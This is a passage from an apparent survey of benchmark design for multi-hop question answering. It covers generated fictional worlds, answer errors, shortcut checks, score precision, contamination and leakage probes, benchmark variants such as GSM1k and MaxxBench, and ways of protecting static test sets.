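### Are the entities really new?

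An invented name may belong to something real. Language models are especially likely to produce such names because the names they invent are plausible. For instance, GPT-4o mini gave a renamed work in SynthWorlds the title of a bestselling novel.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tried to filter out these coincidences. They needed invented articles to study how well a program can trace a model's answer to the training document that supports it. Three language models wrote encyclopedia articles on topics meant to be fictional. A language model then read each title and answered yes or no when asked if the topic was real. Li and colleagues dropped the titles that got a yes and kept 3,537 articles.

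This check takes little compute, but it covers only the title. An article about an invented battle could still contain true statements about a real general. The check also can't detect a topic that the model didn't learn about in training, so it may pass one that a larger model learned well.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, had a small model write 10,000 questions and answers on subjects such as "fictional lighthouses and their keepers". They told it to avoid anything real and rejected repeated entities, but didn't check whether the entities existed. They acknowledge this and don't claim that every answer was unknown to the model they trained. They wanted to measure how much a model forgets as it learns 100 sets of questions in sequence, so a few known answers would do little harm, but the same 10,000 questions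 would be a poor test for contamination.

Another of their datasets avoids the problem by pairing random strings. Each question gives a six-character key and asks for a four-character value, both made of letters and digits. There are 62⁴, or about 14.8 million, possible values, and the key doesn't help a model guess the right one. PhantomWiki assigns jobs to its characters at random, so their names don't help a model guess the answers either, even if a character shares a name with a real person.

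The third dataset uses real questions. Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question five times without documents and dropped the question if any answer was right. This removes questions that the model reliably answers from memory but leaves many that it answers correctly only some of the time. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, the question stays in the dataset with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

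The safest approach is to draw the facts at random after training and also test each model closed-book. The tester can create a baseline for the closed-book test by swapping the reference answers among questions of the same type. A model that matches the true answers more often than the swapped ones has either seen the facts or found a clue in the questions.

### Are the answers right?

When a program derives the answers from its own facts, mistakes can come only from the program's rules or the wording of its questions. A language model can make a mistake in any question it writes, and a database about the real world can be wrong or out of date.

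#### Questions written and checked by a model

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSEVAL*, used a language model for almost the whole process. They collected 449 questions that GPT-5.2 had answered wrongly and had the same model diagnose each error, such as comparing a monthly price with a yearly one. If the error lay in the reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote a new document about invented entities, with a question and answer, designed to cause the same error. Two automated reviewers then checked whether the question was answerable and consistent with the document. The process produced 1,929 questions, including some that depend on missing real-world facts.

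Three people judged about 98% of a sample of questions answerable and nearly all of them unambiguous. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the low scores on the reasoning questions about text documents. GPT-5.2 got only 26.8% of these right, although it had written them, and no other model exceeded 28%. The scores may be low partly because the test used exact match, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently. The raters also judged whether the document supported the given answer, which is easier than finding the answer without help. A stronger check would have people answer the questions before they see the reference answer.

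Using a particular model to write the questions can also give some models an advantage. When Chen, Ma and colleagues had other models write the questions, the rankings stayed largely the same, but Gemini 3 did particularly well on questions written by Gemini 2.5.

#### Questions built on a live database

In *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026), a program picks an entity from Wikidata, such as the Chilean city of Los Ángeles, and uses its properties to compute an answer, such as its population density. A language model then writes a question that gives clues to the city without naming it. The model being tested has to identify the city, find its population and area, and do the division.

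Annotators checked 354 of these questions, with the first author making the final decisions, and judged 76% valid. Of the 86 faulty questions, 30 relied on wrong or outdated data, mostly from company filings that change every quarter. Another 24 had ambiguous descriptions, and in 19 the language model had invented or overstated a fact. For example, the model might write that an organism produced a compound when Wikidata recorded only that the compound had been found in it. Four questions attached a fact to the wrong entity in the chain. One of them described the Nufenen Pass as bordering the Uri Alps, but the pass lies in the Lepontine Alps, and it is that range which borders the Uri Alps.

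A closed, invented world can't go out of date, and fixed templates prevent a language model from overstating a fact. The program can also query the whole world to make sure a description fits only one person.

The 76% is itself uncertain. On 159 questions with two independent judgments, the annotators agreed 76% of the time. Because they approved most questions, they would have agreed on about 66% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, is therefore only

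(0.76 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.3.

Most of the disagreements concerned wording, which people have to interpret. Outdated figures caused few of them.

#### Why hard questions are more often wrong

DRBencher and StressEval select questions that a model fails. Lee and colleagues discard questions that the open model gpt-oss-120b can usually answer, either from memory or with a browser and other tools. Selecting questions this way makes the test harder, but it also increases the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the reference and so appears to fail.

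Suppose 5% of the candidate questions are faulty. The model fails all of those, but only 20% of the sound ones. Among the questions that survive, the faulty share is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%.

A filter can thus turn a small error rate into a serious one, so people should check the questions that remain. Lee and colleagues did this and tested models only on the 268 valid questions. They also repeated the filtering with a different model and found that each of the 89 questions kept by both filters had the same reference answer both times. This is little evidence that the answers are correct, since a program had computed them before either filter ran.

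#### Answers missing from a small world

Even answers found by following links can be incomplete, as in PathQuestion, a 2018 set whose questions combine two or three facts from part of Freebase, a public database. The release includes a small graph made for the questions and the larger graph it came from. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, followed each question's chain of relations through the larger graph and found extra answers for 5,325 of the 7,105 questions. They also found extra answers for 866 of the 2,114 questions in PathQuestion-Large, a companion set built on a bigger database.

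One question asks for the child of the parent of Shah Shuja, a Mughal prince. The only reference answer is Shah Shuja himself, although the larger graph also contains his brothers Aurangzeb, Dara Shikoh and Murad Baksh, whom most people would surely expect as answers.

The extra answers also affected scores. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, reached a listed answer for 63.9% of PathQuestion's test questions on the small graph and 31.4% on the larger one. When Hernandez and colleagues accepted the extra answers, its score on the larger graph rose to 47.8%. About half of the apparent drop therefore came from an incomplete list of answers, assuming the extra answers were correct. Hernandez and colleagues caution that an entity at the end of the right chain isn't always a sensible answer to the question.

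A generated world avoids missing answers if the documents and the answer key come from the same complete set of facts. Its designer still has to decide whether a chain may return to its starting point. For example, the friend of David's friend could be David, and the question should make clear whether he counts as an answer.

### Does a question need all its hops?

Suppose a model receives only the pages on Ruth and Joan Pellow and has to give the job of Ruth's sister. Each page mentions one job, so a model that picks one of the two at random will be right half the time. Without the documents, its chance was less than 1 in 300. The rate of correct guesses therefore depends on how many possible answers appear in the prompt.

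#### Plausible distractors

Adding pages reduces this rate, but the added pages should resemble those needed to answer the question. If nobody else in the documents has a sister, a model can find Joan by looking for the word "sister". A better prompt would include several other pairs of sisters, each with a different job, so that only Ruth's name identifies the right pair.

A lower score after this change doesn't prove that the model had been using a shortcut, because longer prompts are harder in themselves, as the PhantomWiki results showed. To separate the two effects, the tester can make a second version that adds the same amount of irrelevant text instead.

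#### The last hop alone

Another test is to remove the start of the chain, leaving only "What is the job of the sister?" A model should then do no better than guessing among the sisters in the documents. If it does much better, something other than the chain reveals the answer. Yang and colleagues used this kind of check for facts held in memory, along with their search for documents that mention both ends of a chain.

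#### A missing document

The tester can also remove a page needed for the answer. Without Joan's page, the model should be able to name her job only by guessing. It could still answer without Ruth's page, because PhantomWiki's articles list siblings, so Joan's page would name Ruth as her sister and also give Joan's job. The question still combines two facts, but both are on one page.

In longer chains too, a model may need only about half of the pages if each link appears on both people's pages. A designer who wants each hop to lead to a new document should record each link on only one page.

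To test whether a question needs a fact, the tester should remove the fact everywhere and leave the rest of the text alone. For DataDignity, Li and colleagues similarly had a language model make small edits to each article so that it no longer answered five given questions but kept the same topic and most of the same words. A generator can remove a fact more reliably by deleting one triple before it writes the documents.

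A simple measure of how much the answers depend on fact i is

dependence = 1 − (correct answers without fact i / correct answers with every fact).

If a model answers 80 questions correctly with all the facts and 8 without the first fact, the dependence is 1 − 8/80, or 0.9. Those 8 may be lucky guesses, so the tester should compare that count with the number expected from guessing. A low dependence is a reason to look for a shortcut, such as the rare jobs that let search agents skip most of a PhantomWiki chain.

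#### A random walk

Hernandez and colleagues used a random walk as a baseline, which needs no language model. It started at the entity named in the question, ignored the rest of the question, and took three random steps, with the option of staying in place. On the small graph for PathQuestion-Large, it ended at a correct answer 54% of the time, which makes Qwen3 8B's score of 81% on the same graph less impressive. On the larger graph, the random walk scored only 8%.

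Two features of the small graph help explain the high score. Most entities had few outgoing links, so there were few wrong paths to follow. In 33% of the released PathQuestion-Large questions, the starting entity was also a correct answer, so the program could answer correctly by staying there. One of these questions contains the phrase "the recording of recording of Robin_Hood's recording", and its supposed three-hop path never leaves the starting entity. Developers should run such a baseline before releasing generated questions and reject any question whose answer can be reached by a shorter path.

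### Do strange names make questions harder?

Invented names prevent a model from relying on what it already knows about an entity, but they may also be harder to process. A common name such as David is often a single token, while a random string may take several, all of which the model has to copy exactly. If unfamiliar names are harder to process, part of the performance gap between questions about real and invented entities comes from the names themselves rather than from what the model knows.

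*GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026) tested models on graphs in which every label, including those for entity and relation types, was a random string of four to eight characters. Models either received the whole graph in the prompt or explored it with a few simple tools. GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered 29% of the questions correctly with tools and 17.5% without them.

We can't tell from these scores whether the labels made the questions harder, because Ghandi and colleagues didn't test the same graphs with meaningful labels. With tools, though, GPT-4.1 answered all ten questions that only required finding an entity with a given property, so it could evidently handle random strings in a simple lookup. It got none of the ten questions about counting entities right. Models also sometimes found the right evidence but lost points because they didn't give the answer in the required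 form.

Chen, Ma and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 13.9% on StressEval text reasoning questions about invented entities and 59.7% on questions generated without them. But the two sets contained different questions. Leaving out another step, in which GPT-5.2 planned the reasoning before it wrote a question, raised the score almost as much, to 56.8%. The invented names may therefore account for only a small part of the difference.

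MemoReason has better controls because it changed names separately from numbers. New names alone lowered scores by a few points at most. SynthWorlds found no penalty for invented names when models received the right articles. However, both sets compare real names with invented ones, so models are still more familiar with the entities in one version than in the other.

A tester could isolate the effect of names by writing one fictional world in three versions, with ordinary names, pronounceable invented names, and random strings. The training data would contain no facts about the people in any version, so a difference in scores would have to come from the names. Invented relation words would need a separate test, with each word defined in the prompt.

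Until someone runs such a test, ordinary names with random facts seem the best choice for measuring how well a model follows chains, because they keep the answers unpredictable without adding a possible source of difficulty.

### What family trees say about real documents

Each person in PhantomWiki has one full name, and each fact about them has one standard wording. In real documents, a company may appear under three names, two reports may disagree because one is older, and the fact that a reader needs may be in a footnote or missing. A model can be excellent at tracing family relationships through templated sentences and still handle such documents badly.

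DRBencher shows that models often follow the clues to the hidden entity but still get the answer wrong, so a test that checked only the entity would have missed their main weakness. The best of its six models, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the entity in 86% of cases but gave the right final answer in only about 20%. On questions about computer security, the six models identified the entity 82% of the time on average but answered only 1.6% of the questions correctly. They usually failed because they recalled an approximate or wrong figure instead of finding the exact one, and arithmetic mistakes were much rarer.

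The simplicity of a fictional world helps with diagnosis. If a model can't connect Ruth to Joan when both pages are plainly written, it will probably struggle with the same task in a pile of contracts. But a model that succeeds on the plain pages may still fail on the contracts, so a good score supports only a narrow conclusion. Kabra and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since training small models on fictional families improved their answers to questions about Wikipedia, although Wikipedia is also tidier than most workplace document collections.

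A generator could add realistic difficulties one at a time while keeping its answers exact. It could give people nicknames, move facts between long paragraphs, or include an old and a new version of the same record, with a rule that the newer one counts. Testers would then see which change lowers the score. They could also run many models on both the generated set and a carefully checked set of real documents. If the models ranked differently on the two sets, the generated set would be a poor guide for choosing a model to work with real documents.

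### How precise is a score?

A generator can easily produce thousands of questions, but questions about the same invented world are not independent, because many of them use the same people and pages. If members of a large family happen to have confusingly similar names, a model may fail every question that involves that family.

Suppose a model answers half of 1,500 questions correctly. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be

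√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

Now suppose they come from three worlds of 500 questions, and results within a world have a correlation of 0.01. This value is an assumption, and it looks negligible. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99,

where m is the number of questions per world and ρ is the correlation. The standard error grows by the square root of 5.99, from 1.3 points to about 3.2. The 1,500 questions provide only as much information as 250 independent ones.

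More questions about the same worlds help very little, as the table shows. More worlds help a great deal.

| Design | Total questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 worlds of 500 questions | 1,500 | 3.2 points |
| 3 worlds of 5,000 questions | 15,000 | 2.9 points |
| 30 worlds of 50 questions | 1,500 | 1.6 points |

Testers can estimate the correlation by comparing scores across worlds. With 500 independent questions per world, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. A correlation of 0.01 would raise this to 5.5. But three worlds are too few for a reliable estimate. If the standard error comes only from the spread of three scores, a 95% interval should extend about 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of the usual two.

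Rewording a question also doesn't add a new problem to the test. Hernandez and colleagues sorted PathQuestion's 7,105 questions into 2,923 families that shared the same underlying problem. They averaged the results within each family so that a problem with many wordings didn't count more than one with a single wording. Lee and colleagues ran each model three times, which reduces random variation in its answers but leaves the sample of questions unchanged.

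None of these calculations accounts for the choice of templates. The standard error estimates how much a score might change with new worlds from the same generator, but not how much it might change with a different grammar.

#### Why models should share instances

If two models answer questions from different worlds, one may get easier worlds. If each score has a standard error of 3.2 points, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5 points, so a five-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better.

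If both models receive the same worlds and questions, much of this variation cancels out. Suppose the correlation between their scores across possible instances is r = 0.8. The standard error of the difference becomes

3.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 2.0 points.

Sharing instances is also risky because the first company to receive them could train on them. Testers can reduce this risk by running all the models within a short period and then retiring the instances. Models released later need new instances, and testers should also run at least some of the older models on these.

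### Six criteria for tests that change

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed contamination, propose six criteria for judging dynamic benchmarks, whose questions change between evaluations. In the table, D is the seed dataset, such as an existing benchmark; Dᵢ is the version that run i produces from it; and n(D) is the number of questions in D.

| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correctness | average of S(Yᵢ, G(Xᵢ)) |
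| Scalability | average of n(Dᵢ) / (n(D) × cost of run i) |
| Collision rate | average of n(Dᵢ ∩ Dⱼ) / n(D), for different runs i and j |
| Repeat trials | average of the smallest k for which D₁ to Dₖ together contain all of Dᵢ |
| Stability of complexity | variance of Ψ(Dᵢ) |
| External diversity | average of Θ(Dᵢ, D) |
| Internal diversity | average of Θ(Dᵢ, Dⱼ), for different runs i and j |
| Interpretability | no formula |

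Collision rate and repeat trials both measure collision, and the two kinds of diversity form one criterion. In the first formula, Xᵢ is the input, Yᵢ is the reference answer, G (in practice, possibly a human expert) supplies the true answer, and S compares the reference answer with the true one. Ψ measures how complex the questions are, and Θ measures how different two sets are.

Suppose a generator can make only 1,000 different questions and picks 100 at random for each instance. Two instances will share 10 questions on average, so the collision rate, meaning the average fraction of an instance's questions that also appear in another, is 10%. Someone would need to generate about 50 new instances to see every question in a given test. For PhantomWiki with random seeds, the collision rate is effectively zero and the number of instances needed is astronomically large.

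Some of the formulas don't suit invented worlds. Chen and colleagues allow the seed dataset to be empty when a generator creates everything from scratch, but its size, n(D), is then zero, and the formulas for scalability and collision rate divide by n(D). External diversity can't be measured either, because there is no seed data to compare the questions with. A tester could instead measure scalability in questions per dollar and collision rate as overlaps divided by the size of an instance.

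Stability helps separate contamination from a change in difficulty, but its name is confusing because a higher value means a less stable test. PhantomWiki can calculate the exact number of reasoning steps in each question, but this count leaves out other sources of difficulty, such as document length. Correctness is harder to measure because the tester needs a reliable source of true answers. DRBencher's annotators often disagreed about whether a question was valid.

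Interpretability means that people can follow how the program made a question, which reduces the need to check each one by hand. Chen and colleagues rate 22 dynamic benchmarks and find no support for interpretability in any of the seven they classify as based on language models. This seems a fair reason to prefer rules where they are adequate. But a clear rule can still be wrong, as PhantomWiki's faulty counting questions showed.

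The criteria don't cover whether a question needs every hop or whether success on the test predicts success elsewhere. They also leave out much of the danger of training on the generator. Chen and colleagues introduce collision partly to assess whether a public benchmark remains reliable after developers train on its output, but the formula counts only repeated questions. One remedy would be a second collision rate for templates, which would be 100% for PhantomWiki with its usual settings.

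## Generated sets and static public benchmarks compared

Researchers who train models on invented worlds still report results on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, partly because readers know these sets and can compare the scores with earlier ones.

### Three sets built on Wikipedia

For HotpotQA, a 2018 benchmark, crowd workers read two linked Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a question that needed both. One question was what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The bridge entity is Shirley Temple, who later became the US chief of protocol.

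2WikiMultihopQA (2020) relied more on a program, which filled templates with triples from Wikidata and matched them to Wikipedia articles. It is a generated set about real entities, and it became a static benchmark when it was published in one fixed version.

MuSiQue followed in 2021. It joins one-hop questions from existing sets into chains of two to four hops, a method SynthWorlds later borrowed. It was designed so that models could not answer the questions without the text, but this could only be checked against the models of the time. Gu and colleagues point out that Llama-3.3-70B, a much later open model, scores an F1 of over 26 on MuSiQue with no documents.

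New tests still reuse old questions. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) includes a HotpotQA task in a Stanford leaderboard for models that accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The task hides the necessary paragraphs among many irrelevant ones. A model that already knows about Shirley Temple's career can answer a question about it without doing the search that the long prompt is meant to test.

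#### The same questions, newer models

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* how quickly a fixed question set becomes outdated. They asked three Qwen models with different training cutoffs questions about films and sports from March 2024, without giving them any documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Qwen2-72B (June 2023) | Qwen2.5-72B (October 2023) | Qwen3-32B (mid-2024) |
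|---|---|---|---|
| Films, all | 24.4 | 34.3 | 43.9 |
| Films, fast-changing facts | 5.4 | 15.6 | 22.3 |
| Sports, all | 16.2 | 23.8 | 32.7 |
| Sports, fast-changing facts | 3.8 | 11.6 | 27.4 |

When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune*, from 2021. The newest answered *Dune: Part Two*, from 2024, although it has fewer than half as many parameters.

Lin and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain such gains, because the newest model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was only 6.7% higher than the oldest one's. That percentage means little because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. The newer model's 84-point lead implies that voters would prefer it about 62% of the time, a noticeable improvement. The sports questions about fast-changing facts are better evidence, because accuracy on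 them rose sevenfold while accuracy on all the sports questions only doubled.

If the stated training cutoffs are right, Qwen2.5 was trained before the questions existed, so its gain over Qwen2 would have to come from general ability and from overlap between its training data and the facts tested. Qwen3's training data may also contain the questions themselves.

### Reproducing a test from memory

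*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, looks for test-item leakage directly. The researchers examined four public base models, meaning models that have finished their main training on text but haven't yet learned to act as assistants. A base model simply continues whatever text it receives, and the test takes advantage of this:

1. The tester gives the model a few solved examples, usually five, and one question from a benchmark.
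2. The tester turns off the signals that normally end an answer, so the model keeps writing.
3. A program compares the extra text with all the other items in the same benchmark, leaving out the examples and the question in the prompt.

An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any accompanying options or passage, and the reference answer together. The program ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but rejected paraphrases. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count.

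A match under this rule is hard to explain unless the model saw the item in training, because the prompt contained no part of it. After answering one OpenBookQA question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next 15 in the order of the test file, and 14 of them matched completely. Its HumanEval output reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

The researchers used 20 benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of items that leaked from seven of them.

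| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| DROP (reading) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
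| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |

#### Scoring leaked items as wrong

To estimate how much a score depends on leaked items, the researchers marked them all wrong and kept the total number of questions the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE had the highest original average over the 20 benchmarks, 85.2, ahead of MiMo (80.0), Hy3 (79.9) and DeepSeek (78.0). It had the lowest Anti-Hack score, 68.6, behind Hy3 (78.6), DeepSeek (76.5) and MiMo (75.0).

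This correction can lower a score far too much, because a model might have solved a leaked item anyway. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6 to 14.2, while the other three models, with no detected leaks, scored between 88 and 96 on the same test. ERNIE is very unlikely to be that much worse at basic science.

The published figures allow a milder estimate. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of items that did not leak gives the model's accuracy on those items:

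accuracy on the rest = Anti-Hack score / (1 − share leaked).

For GPQA, this is 32.8 / (1 − 0.346), or about 50%. The table shows the results for ERNIE on three benchmarks, in percent.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on the rest | Other three models, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99 | 97 | 88 to 96 |
| GSM8K | 92 | 86 | 72 to 85 |
| GPQA | 76 | 50 | 48 to 51 |

ERNIE's lead on GPQA disappears when the leaked items are excluded. Its original score of 59 was therefore perhaps 9 points too high, a serious error but much smaller than the 26 points the correction removes. On the other two benchmarks, ERNIE still does at least as well as its rivals.

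The remaining items may be easier or harder than average, which would bias this estimate. Scoring all four models on the same remaining items would be fairer. Some of those items may also have leaked without the probe detecting it, and the researchers warn that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data were clean.

The probe can miss much of the contamination in HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but stricter checks and reference solutions that can differ. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the problems but gave HumanEval+'s own solution for only 6.1%. Because the matching rule was so strict, the correction lowered ERNIE's score by only six points, which was too little.

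WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other without having seen it in training. Each of the four models reproduced between 12% and 15% of the items. The researchers say these matches aren't evidence of leakage, but the Anti-Hack average still includes a penalty for them. The matches account for more than a third of DeepSeek's and Hy3's small losses.

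#### Why trivia hardly leaked

TriviaQA and DROP are closer to multi-hop question answering than programming problems are, and few of their items leaked word for word. Even those few may overstate the leakage from DROP, because it has several questions about each passage, and a model could copy the passage from its prompt and happen to write one of the other questions. This might also explain why DeepSeek reproduced the question alone for 12.5% of DROP items but the whole item for only 3.3%.

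Even so, the four models answered 84% to 89% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without any documents. They had evidently learned the facts in training, whether or not the training data included the questions. A search for leaked questions won't detect this overlap in facts.

The study did not include HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue. Fact overlap seems likely to matter more than leaked questions for those sets, because their facts come from Wikipedia and also appear in many other places. Removing every copy of MuSiQue from the training data would not remove facts such as the details of Shirley Temple's life.

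### Familiar tasks and new variants

Another way to look for inflated scores is to compare a model's scores on a public test and on a new version of it. If the model scores lower on the new version, contamination may have inflated its public score, or the new version may be harder.

#### GSM1k matches the difficulty

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took unusual care to rule out the second explanation. They paid people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any problem where the two answers differed. They also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. They kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems, which form GSM1k.

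They then checked how well the two sets matched. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two early language models, trained on data from before GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets, although models of that age could solve few such problems.

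Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, which also suggests memorisation. The leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop.

Strong models whose scores show no inflation may still have trained on test data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and the company seems unlikely to have kept the test out of only its largest model's training data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. Leakage can't raise a score much if the model would have got nearly everything right anyway. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved over half of the new problems.

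#### GSM-Symbolic changes names and numbers

A generator can make variants with much less work. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one 50 times with different names and numbers, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants.

Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers in similar ranges, so they regard contamination as one possible explanation. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if the original numbers happened to be slightly easier to work with, every model would have benefited. The result for 21 of the 25 models would then be much weaker evidence than it appears.

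The differences between models are more useful. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each scored about the same on the old and new questions, while Gemma 2 9B and several Phi models did noticeably worse on the new ones. A slight change in difficulty should have affected all of them to some extent.

Other versions of the test deliberately changed the difficulty. Adding steps to a question lowered scores, and adding a sentence that looked relevant but wasn't lowered them by up to 65%. These results show how easily models could be distracted in 2024, but they provide little evidence about contamination, since a distraction can mislead a model that has never seen the original question.

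#### MaxxBench changes programming tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, applies the idea to programming agents. It is based on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE limited contamination because its tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the projects.

MaxxBench modifies the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring lower-case filenames, and updates the solutions and checks to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of the experiment with two models:

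| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The researchers read this as a sign of "benchmaxxing", their term for optimising a model for a benchmark without training it on the test items. Training on the generator is a similar practice for generated tests. The drops are large, but the modified tasks may also be harder. If an agent with no previous exposure to the tasks missed the changed requirement in one task in ten, its score would fall from 75.8% to about 68%. An agent that breaks a rule about filenames may be following a memorised version of the task, or it may have missed the rule.

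#### Separating leakage from difficulty

A model known to be clean can serve as a control. The tester would give both versions to that model and to the suspect one, then calculate

excess drop = drop of the suspect model − drop of the clean model.

Suppose a suspect model falls from 84% to 68% and a clean model of similar ability falls from 80% to 70%. The clean model's 10-point drop reflects the extra difficulty, and the remaining 6 points of the suspect model's drop may reflect contamination. The MaxxBench results don't allow this calculation because nobody knows whether either model is clean. The 2.5-point difference between their drops is also too small to mean much with 89 tasks.

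Uncontaminated models of similar ability are hard to find, especially for tests that have been public for years. A generator avoids part of this problem because it can control difficulty, most closely with matched pairs like those in SynthWorlds.

Sometimes a model's reasoning shows that it has seen a task before, without any need to test it on a variant. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test for agents, have checks that the instructions don't mention. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying each voice's range. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden checks used. Textbooks also give typical ranges, so this example is weak evidence by itself. But according to an automatic judge, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with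 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

### The case for keeping static sets

Despite these problems, static benchmarks have a variety of wording that generated worlds can't yet match. People wrote HotpotQA's questions in their own words, about articles that other people had written for readers, while PhantomWiki's text comes from templates.

Static sets also cover far more subjects. MMLU covers 57, and HotpotQA's questions can be about almost anything on Wikipedia, while PhantomWiki's are limited to relatives, friends, jobs, hobbies and dates of birth.

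Because the questions in a static benchmark don't change, researchers can test people on them once and compare every later model with those scores. They can also measure human performance on generated questions, as Sinha and colleagues did for CLUTRR, but they have to test people again if a new grammar or a larger world changes the difficulty.

Perhaps the best argument for a fixed set is that old models become unavailable. When a company withdraws a commercial model, outsiders cannot run it on a newly generated set, so its published score on a static benchmark may be the only way to compare it with current models.

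Published scores are often less comparable than they look. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies publish results for programming agents with very little information about the prompts, the tools or the program that runs the model. Marie considers it too simple to conclude from the figures published in early September 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at such work than GPT-6 and far better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Leaderboards such as Mai and Attia's can avoid this problem by running every model the same way.

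Contamination also tends to make a fixed set exaggerate progress over time, because newer models are usually more likely to have been trained on the questions and the facts behind them. The tester can partly correct for this by publishing the closed-book score next to the score with documents.

### Protecting a fixed set

Test makers have tried several ways to keep static benchmarks out of training data. Chen and colleagues survey the main ones and their limits.

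A canary string is a unique piece of text that the makers of a benchmark put in every file so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. This works only if developers cooperate, and someone who copies a question into a forum post usually won't include the string. If a model can produce the string, its training data probably included the benchmark.

Test makers publish the questions in encrypted form so that web crawlers can't collect readable copies, and the licence forbids people to redistribute altered copies. The tester still has to decrypt the questions before sending them to a commercial model. The TRUCE system uses special hardware and cryptography to keep both the test questions and the model's weights confidential during the test, but it requires extra computation.

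Other benchmark makers publish the questions but withhold the answers, and score the models' answers themselves. Outsiders then can't study the errors in detail or check the reference answers. Chen and colleagues list HumanEval among the tests with withheld answers. This seems to be a mistake, since two of the base models reproduced most of its reference solutions.

None of these measures helps much with fact overlap, because developers will still train models on Wikipedia.

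#### Private tests

A test with entirely private questions and documents offers more protection. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%, which would let outsiders check the work. They also held back a few extra problems that they never sent to any company. Comparing results on the main set and the extra problems might reveal whether the main set had leaked through a commercial service.

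Private documents can be expensive. Specific Labs licensed private code from other businesses for *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) and asked agents to do work such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public web, but the test has only ten tasks. Eight combinations of model and software each attempted every task eight times, and the best succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts.

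Generating a world from a secret seed costs almost nothing and protects against contamination about as well as Real-SWE does, but Real-SWE has the advantage that its tasks are work someone wanted done.

### Do the two kinds of test rank models alike?

If models always ranked in the same order on generated and static sets, contamination would matter little to someone who only wants to pick the best model. Some earlier experimental results allow a rough comparison.

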